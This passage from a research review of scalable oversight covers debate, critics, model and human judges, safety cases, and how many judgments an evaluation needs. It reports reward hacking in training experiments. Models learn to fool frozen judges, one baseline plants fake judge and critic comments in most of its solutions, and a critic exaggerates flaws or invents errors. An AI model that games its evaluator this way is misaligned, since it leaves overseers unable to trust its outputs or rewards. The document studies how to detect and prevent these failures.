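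In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems against judges with frozen weights. There was no critic. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps. The second column gives the chance, before training, that the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Right answer scored higher | Answers the judge accepted | Answers actually right |
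|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Training the same model on the true answers left it at 32%, so a better judge could have prevented the losses but probably not produced a gain in so short a run. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at the start came to accept fewer additional wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69). Wang cannot tell from so few pairings whether this reflects the judge's own ability or how much better it was than the model being trained.

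### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

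The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Alice writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right, and her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, Bob reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both parts and learns from both. The team also trained a model on the true answers to estimate how well it could do with a perfect judge. In the other runs, they used the true answers only for measurement.

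To detect hacking, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. MCC is then 0.61 and the average reward is about 0.72. If Alice learns to write more convincingly without solving more problems, the judge might accept all 70 right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The reward would then rise to 0.94 and MCC would fall to 0.39. The team counted a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking.

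Under the baseline, MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. Under debate, MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and this ceiling, or 45%. This gain probably understates the practical benefit, because the team needed the true answers to find the baseline's peak. A developer without them would not know when to stop training.

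The baseline model learned some crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or from Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge's weights had not changed. A developer might have filtered out the fake comments, which would have made the baseline harder to beat.

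The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the critic's effect. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to remain stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking. The team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but says this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate is based on four debate runs and three baseline runs.

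### A weaker judge, a rebuttal and a word limit

The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Without a critic, the model quickly hacked this judge. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly the same as with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had no advantage. Elasky and colleagues also found little use for rebuttals when they tested debate without training, so a round that hardly changes verdicts on fixed answers may still help during training.

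Bob learned to hack the judge as well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post about the paper, reports that accuracy collapsed in early runs that had no word limit on his critiques. The limit prevented the collapse but leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, he wrote in capitals and called flaws catastrophic. The team tolerates some of this because it keeps only Alice's first answer after training, and it compares Bob to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. But Bob's conduct still matters to the extent that it changes Alice's rewards, because she has less reason to be right if he can win through emphasis.

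Another test suggests that the judge limited what a critic could achieve. When the team kept Alice fixed and trained Bob, the critic, using the true answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When Bob's reward instead depended on leading the judge to the right verdict, Bob improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

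Changing the rules did not always help. When the judge had to choose between two solutions, the model hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the model eventually hacked the judge more severely.

The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and in some runs told Bob to mislead the judge. Training largely overrode Alice's instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs. But with the weakened judge, Bob continued to invent errors. The team calls this a fairly mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently from one told to do so.

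Hacking seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers lost a larger share of its performance on new problems than the baseline lost of its reward. This is probably because a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every question, but may need different mathematics for each problem. Training on even a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on other questions.

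### Does the critic need training too?

In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, so the team concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found no such need in an experiment without weight updates. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker open model judged every combination. The researchers then imitated training by drawing n solutions and keeping the one the judge scored highest. A larger n selects more strongly for solutions the judge scores highly.

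Without a critic, more pressure made solutions to programming and formal proof tasks more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique reduced this problem, but using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. On visual puzzles, more pressure improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

These findings can both be right. Reinforcement learning lets a model invent new ways around a fixed critic, which can't happen when the critic only chooses among 50 existing solutions. The Arcadia experiment also used only 28 selected questions, and its researchers say they could easily have missed a small benefit from improving the critic. The DeepMind result is closer to real training, but it comes from preliminary runs without published figures.

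Wells and colleagues (2026) provide another comparison, on easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, debate training made proposed solutions more accurate than a lone proposer's, but less accurate than training on the true answers did. The critics also learned to exploit the judge. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the protocols gave similar results, probably because that judge could already mark almost every solution correctly. Each comparison came from a single random seed. The DeepMind team used harder problems partly so that the judge and the model would start with more room to improve.

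Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have also used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers.

### Earlier evidence from self-play

Michael and colleagues' 2023 study of human debaters ended with a plan to train a model judge on the verdicts of skilled people and then train debaters against that judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael carried out a version of this plan in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to win arguments about short stories that the judge could not read.

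Training the models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶), while training consultants to be more persuasive did not improve it. Khan and colleagues had seen a similar benefit when they made debaters more persuasive by selecting arguments instead of training the models. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time in debate and 68% in consultancy. Accuracy was 75% in double consultancy, where the judge hears both sides but neither answers the other, so most of debate's 9-point advantage came from hearing both sides, and refutation added little.

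Having an opponent may have mattered more for what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while consultants appeared to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Debaters' success with the original judge correlated strongly with their success with GPT-4o (0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the particular judge they trained against. Both the models and the story task are now dated, so the small effect of refutation may not apply to current debaters.

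### A dial for optimisation pressure

The 2026 image experiment mentioned in the previous section lets researchers vary how hard an agent exploits its judge. The judge sees four of the 36 cells in an image and has to name what the image shows. In consultancy, an agent that sees the whole image names a class, such as the digit 8, and chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the cells to make the judge doubt that class. A program calculates the agents' moves from the judge's responses, without any learning by the agents. A method called quantilization controls how close those moves come to the best possible ones.

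A quantilizer ranks the available options, here the 58,905 ways to choose four cells, by how well they serve the agent and picks one at random from the top of the list. An agent that picks from the whole list chooses at random, while one that considers only the top option is the strongest possible. If the agent picks from the top 1%, no option can be more than 100 times as likely as under random choice. So if one option in 10,000 would fool the judge, this agent picks such an option at most 1% of the time, whereas the strongest agent might pick one every time.

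The experimenters applied quantilization to the choice of cells but always let the agent name the class it expected to score best. They measured how often that class was right, because the agent's answer is what a developer would keep after training. The judge had learned from random views and was not trained further. In the "altered" image sets, they removed simple statistical cues that could give away the class.

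| Images | Random views | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

When the agents went from random choice to full strength, the consultant lost between 3 and 23 points, depending on the images, while the debaters lost at most 4. At full strength, debate led consultancy by 5 to 23 points, so the gap between the protocols depends heavily on how strong the agents are.

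The column for random views is a hard baseline to beat because it amounts to an ensemble of the same judge. An agent that cannot select evidence names the class the judge favours on average over all possible views. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time from one random view, but this average was right 93.5% of the time. Even at its best level of agent strength, debate beat the ensemble by less than 3 points on every set.

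A developer couldn't always use the ensemble instead. A few random cells often reveal something about an image, but a few random lines from a long book will rarely answer a question about its plot. With a book, someone has to select the evidence, so protection against misleading selections matters more.

### Training the judge alongside the agents

Training the judge removed nearly all of debate's advantage in the second half of the image experiment. The judge learned from the views that the agents chose to show it, and it also saw which class the agent had named. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%. On the altered clothing images, consultancy rose from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with the trained one, and the best form of debate reached 76.2%.

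The two halves also differ in that agents facing a trained judge searched only 1,296 sampled views instead of all 58,905, which gave them fewer chances to find the judge's mistakes. But in a related run on the clothing images, with a judge trained for each level of search, increasing the search from 324 views to 1,296 raised consultancy's accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%. This may not hold for searches outside that range.

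The trained judge mostly accepted the agent's claim. This worked because training penalised the judge for accepting false claims, so the agent could rarely gain from making one. But the design was easy to get wrong. When the experimenters trained the judge only to say whether the agent's claim was correct, the agent's answers became no better than random guesses in most runs. The judge still kept improving at its task, since a judge can be very accurate about worthless answers by learning to reject them all.

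The image judges trained on true labels, which scalable oversight usually lacks. A developer with the true answer to every question could reward the model directly. Training a judge is useful when what it learns from questions with known answers carries over to questions without them, and the image experiment didn't test this. Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts instead, but these can pass on human mistakes. In 2023, Radhakrishnan tried training language models as both judges and debaters. Kenton and colleagues described the results as promising, while Arnesen and colleagues say they showed no significant gain in judge accuracy.

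*J-Zero* (2026) describes a way to update a judge without outside labels. One model learns to set difficult tasks and another learns to solve them. The judge then learns to prefer the solver's answers to those of the task-setter, which has had no training in answering. These preference labels don't depend on the judge's own scores, but they are based on which model should usually answer better, so they can be wrong about a particular answer.

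Better calibration may also help a judge stay accurate while a model is trained against it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge trained to give accurate probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.074 on the changing answers of the model it was rewarding, compared with 0.141 for a more standard judge built on the same model. Its average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy. The standard judge's rewards were also too low rather than too high, so this is evidence that the calibrated judge gave more accurate rewards, but not that it resisted an attack that defeated the standard judge.

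### Protocol design, judge training or both?

With a frozen judge, these results favour work on the protocol. Debate made training more stable at DeepMind and protected the image judge from strong agents. In both cases, the protocol mattered less when the judge was better. The extra rebuttal helped only the weakened judge at DeepMind, and training the image judge nearly eliminated debate's lead over consultancy. Wells and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced a weak judge with a strong one. Over the range tested, a better judge and a better protocol were partly substitutes, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment without training.

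Training a judge requires reliable verdicts to learn from, while debate can run without them. But the DeepMind team had the true answers while it adjusted the game, so it could see when accuracy collapsed. A developer working on open-ended research would find it harder to tell whether a critic was winning because it had found real errors. A judge less biased toward length would ease that problem and might allow longer critiques, so some of the benefit of a better judge would come from the protocols it makes usable.

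## Where should research on verification put its effort?

Researchers have proposed five main ways to improve verification: training model judges to match people, studying human judges directly, building better critics, auditing judges before use, and designing protocols with guarantees. Each addresses a different cause of wrong verdicts, so the most useful one for a task depends on what causes the errors there. Researchers can learn much of this for one task from a few hundred questions with known answers, but a general comparison of judges and protocols would take thousands of judgments.

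### Model judges that imitate people

In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to work on the judge first. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reviewed Kenton and colleagues' experiments, in which debate gave weak judges little help unless the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good to them, so they blamed the judging. They planned to train model judges as better proxies for human ones, then train debaters with the debate protocol and see whether the results improved. They chose model judges mainly because a team can test protocols faster with them than with people. The team still expected to use human judges when training a model in practice. Elasky and colleagues point to a related problem with human verdicts. Developers usually collect them in advance, and the model in training has changed by the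 time they use them.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the DeepMind oversight team's effort was going into debate experiments by then. The judge in the training experiment published that August was an off-the-shelf model, not one trained to imitate people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives a different reason for using a model judge: developers may well have each generation of models supervise the next. The judge would then be the actual supervisor, not a stand-in for a person, so accuracy would matter more than similarity to human judgment. These aims can conflict, because a judge that imitated people perfectly would also make their mistakes.

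Instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for training it on human verdicts. Carro and colleagues ran panels of one person and two model judges, one model assigned a true belief and the other a false one. Across the stages of the experiment, accuracy differed by 62 to 66 points between the two kinds of model judge, but by only 27 to 32 points between people with true and false beliefs.

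### People as judges

UK AISI argues for studying people directly. In its alignment agenda, it asks how developers should organise human judging of subclaims during training, and invites researchers to propose and test designs. Voudouris and colleagues likewise treat alignment as a human problem, because the pace, scale and opacity of AI systems make them hard to supervise.

One reason to run such tests is that help from AI can make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its strategy, warns that a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this problem in fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An AI assistant made raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence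 and verdict. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as unsafe plans, deception and bias. Groups of three people voting without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Because the groups and Claude got some different questions wrong, a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

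This advantage shrank when the models helped. When Sonnet offered people three possible answers with short reasons, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An experimenter who measured only overall accuracy would have missed both drops. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause, and they did not test debate.

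### Better critics and audits before use

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic clearly beat the unaided judge, which supports putting effort into better critics. The DeepMind team adds that debate has a better chance of keeping up with more capable models than repeatedly updating the judge, because debate uses the stronger model to assist the judge. However, Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. So the critic's advantage may not grow with scale.

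A better critic also helps little if the judge can't use the criticism. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic may have had trouble convincing the judge partly because the rules required the judge to assess the final answer and not the reasoning. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so the judge has to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming the flaw. Judging the reasoning would avoid this, but the judge would then reject right answers with faulty arguments.

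Elasky and colleagues propose auditing, before deployment, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. This audit probably needs the fewest resources of the five programmes, since it requires no training and only a sample of questions with known answers. The evidence that it predicts when debate will help comes from five pairings of models. It also can't detect weaknesses that a model discovers only by training against the judge.

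### What a safety case needs from the judge and the protocol

UK AISI's alignment team also works on protocols with what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property, given enough resources such as good human data and training time. The team takes this approach because it thinks experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence of safety, and full formal verification may be too hard. It also argues that researchers can work on most of the open problems in parallel, and that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists.

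The team sketches safety cases to identify the missing proofs and experiments. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for trusting a system in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, concerns an AI system that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre. The system might work for 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, then return something like a research paper.

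The argument requires debate training to make the system answer correctly nearly all the time. Nobody can check most of the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary examination in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. Debate has to produce nearly the same answers as this examination, and the examination's answers have to be correct.

| Claim | Concerns | Evidence proposed |
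|---|---|---|
| People's verdicts have limited systematic error | Judge | Trial debates, checked against known answers where possible |
| The model that simulates people's verdicts adds limited systematic error | Judge | Tests showing that it lacks the ability to deceive |
| Debate reaches nearly the same result as the full examination | Protocol | A proof |
| The structure of the full examination leads to the truth | Protocol | Theoretical arguments |
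| Small changes in probabilities do not change the result | Protocol | None yet |
| Good play requires only realistic computing power | Protocol | A proof |

The case also needs claims that concern neither the judge nor the protocol. For example, the developer must show that the models did not avoid trying strategies that training would have rewarded, and that a few errors in use could not cause a disaster.

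The protocol claims mostly need proofs and the judge claims need experiments, so neither kind of research can replace the other. The errors described by the two judge claims can also add together. If people are wrong on 2% of the questions that reach them, and the model differs from people on another 3%, the model could be wrong on up to 5%. DeepMind's 2024 plan would have reduced the model's disagreement with people but not people's own errors.

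Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest giving people better tools and finding the right number and type of judges, but also changing the protocol so that debaters can block questions people are likely to get wrong. UK AISI's post on systematic human error explains that designers of such a protocol would need an assumption from cognitive science about human error that is plausible, testable in experiments, and usable in a proof.

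*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether one person can correctly judge each small question that a protocol produces. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is to deciding whether an AI system is scheming, and a mistake could invalidate any conclusion that relies on the experiment. Dividing the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

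*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection, that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it has been developed. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which requires the developer to keep retraining the system while it is in use.

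Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques. Irving, a co-author, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving the institute to start a nonprofit. It will pursue several approaches to alignment because he thinks no single one is all that likely to work.

### A diagnostic order for a new task

Developers have little practical experience to guide them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. A developer with a new task therefore has to test the judge, the critic and the protocol on questions with known answers. The tests that need the fewest resources should come first, because their results may make the others unnecessary.

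The developer should first have the judge mark a set of proposed answers as right or wrong without seeing any arguments. Macro-F1 is a better measure of the results than accuracy, for the reasons given earlier. If the judge already marks nearly all the answers correctly, debate can improve the results only a little, and the developer needs either harder questions or no protocol at all. If most of the mistakes have a simple cause, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, it takes less work to correct that before testing anything else.

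Next, the critic should mark the same answers so the developer can calculate the critic-judge gap. If the critic is no better than the judge, a longer debate is unlikely to help, and the developer should instead train the critic or find another model for the role. A critic from a different developer is worth testing even if its overall score is similar, because it may detect different errors.

The third test is whether the judge checks what the critic says. The judge now sees each answer with one critique, and the developer compares the judge's accuracy when the critic is right with its accuracy when the critic is wrong. A judge who always agrees with the critic does well when the critic is right and fails whenever it is wrong. Capable critics make few mistakes, so the developer may need to add deliberately false critiques. This test is more informative than looking for a check in the judge's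 explanation, since judges sometimes describe checks they didn't do. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people need this test as much as models do.

Protocols are worth comparing only after that. The developer can give the same judge the same answers with no argument, with the proposer's defence, with one critique, and with a full debate. If one critique works as well as the full debate, as it did for Elasky and colleagues, further rounds waste money unless the developer plans to train on the verdicts.

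| Result | Where to invest |
|---|---|
| The unaided judge is nearly always right | Harder test questions |
| The critic is no better than the judge | Training or replacing the critic |
| The judge rejects sound criticism | Training the judge, or clearer instructions |
| The judge accepts false criticism | Tools for checking claims, and training on false critiques |
| A full debate beats a single critique | Protocol design |
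| The critic knows an answer is wrong but can't find the flaw | Protocols that deal with obfuscated arguments |

The third test has the least evidence that it predicts anything extra, because the second test alone would have picked out the same pairings in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A developer who plans to use the verdicts as rewards should also repeat the tests on new answers during training, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge by then.

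### How many judgments a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that if a real difference of a given size exists, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. For two separate groups, the usual rule for the number of judgments in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average accuracy, d is the difference to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power.

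| Difference to detect | Average accuracy | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50% | About 100 |
| 9 points | 50% | About 500 |
| 5 points | 50% | About 1,600 |
| 2 points | 77% | About 6,900 |

In Carro and colleagues' study, people's final accuracy differed by roughly nine points between debate and consultancy. With 92 and 80 people in the two groups, the study had only about a one in five chance of detecting a real difference of that size. It could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more.

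The last row of the table applies to a choice a developer might face between a better judge and a better protocol. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges scored 78% in consultancy and model judges scored 76% in debate. Finding out whether that 2-point difference is real would take about 14,000 judgments in total, and a developer might reasonably decide that the difference is too small to justify collecting them.

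Testing whether debate helps one judge more than another also requires many judgments, because it involves four groups instead of two. When accuracy is near 50%, detecting a 9-point difference in how much debate helps the two judges takes about 1,000 judgments per group, or roughly 4,000 in total. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 16,000.

Detecting a 9-point difference requires 1,000 judgments. Collecting that many from people is possible, since Shi and colleagues gathered 35,613, but difficult questions take time. If each judgment took 20 minutes, as in Recchia and colleagues' study of people researching GPT-4's answers, 1,000 judgments would take about 330 hours.

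Model judges can reduce the sample size needed because the same judge can rule on the same questions under both protocols. Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict under only one of the two protocols on 20% of the questions. Detecting a 9-point difference in accuracy then takes about 190 questions, each judged twice. People would remember a question they had already judged, but each person can still judge under both protocols if the questions are different.

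Adding questions to a study is usually better than adding judges, if the true answers are available, because verdicts on the same question tend to be correlated. For example, if a study collects ten verdicts on each of 50 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 verdicts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

### Measuring judges when true answers are scarce

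True answers may be harder to obtain than verdicts. To need fewer of them, a developer can have another model grade the verdicts, check a small sample of its grades against the truth, and use the errors in that sample to correct the grader's overall estimate. This correction is called debiasing. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 paper from the International Conference on Learning Representations, proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half.

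An example with two-option questions shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the judge and the grader each get 900 of 1,000 questions right. In the best case, the grader is right on all 100 questions the judge got wrong, so its own 100 mistakes all fall on questions the judge got right. The two then disagree 200 times, and only half of those disagreements reveal a mistake by the judge.

With a standard correction, the share of true labels saved equals the squared correlation between the grader's marks and the truth. In this example that is 44%, even if the grader's marks are free and unlimited, so an estimate that would have required 500 true labels requires about 280. The best possible saving approaches half as the judge's accuracy approaches 100%. If the grader catches only 50 of the judge's 100 mistakes, with the same overall accuracy, the saving falls to 20%. The savings in the paper's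 experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

This limit matters for oversight because the judge is often the best available source of verdicts, and any grader is likely to be no better. To overcome it, a developer needs a more accurate source for at least some questions. UK AISI's agenda includes tests called sandwiching, which compare a person assisted by a model with someone who has more expertise or better resources. The expert's answers can serve as true labels. According to the agenda, however, tasks that people can easily check may be unusually favourable to oversight methods and may hide how they fail.

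A developer who knows roughly how often a grader errs can also calculate a range for a judge's true accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) bases its estimates on how often the grader accepts right and wrong answers, instead of treating its marks as the truth. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a judge's verdicts, including 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 67%. If the grader might accept anywhere from 20% to 40% of wrong verdicts, the judge's accuracy could be between 60% and 71%. That range is too wide to detect a 9-point gap between protocols, so the developer would still need true labels to narrow it.

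Comparing the accuracy of two protocols can take far fewer labels than measuring the accuracy of either. If both lead to the same verdict on a proposed answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the true label can't affect the difference in their accuracy. The developer needs labels only where the verdicts differ. In the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues' judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of questions. Measuring the effect of rebuttals on accuracy over 1,000 such questions would take 10 to 60 true labels. Measuring their effect on macro-F1 would take more, because macro-F1 also depends on how many of the shared verdicts were right.
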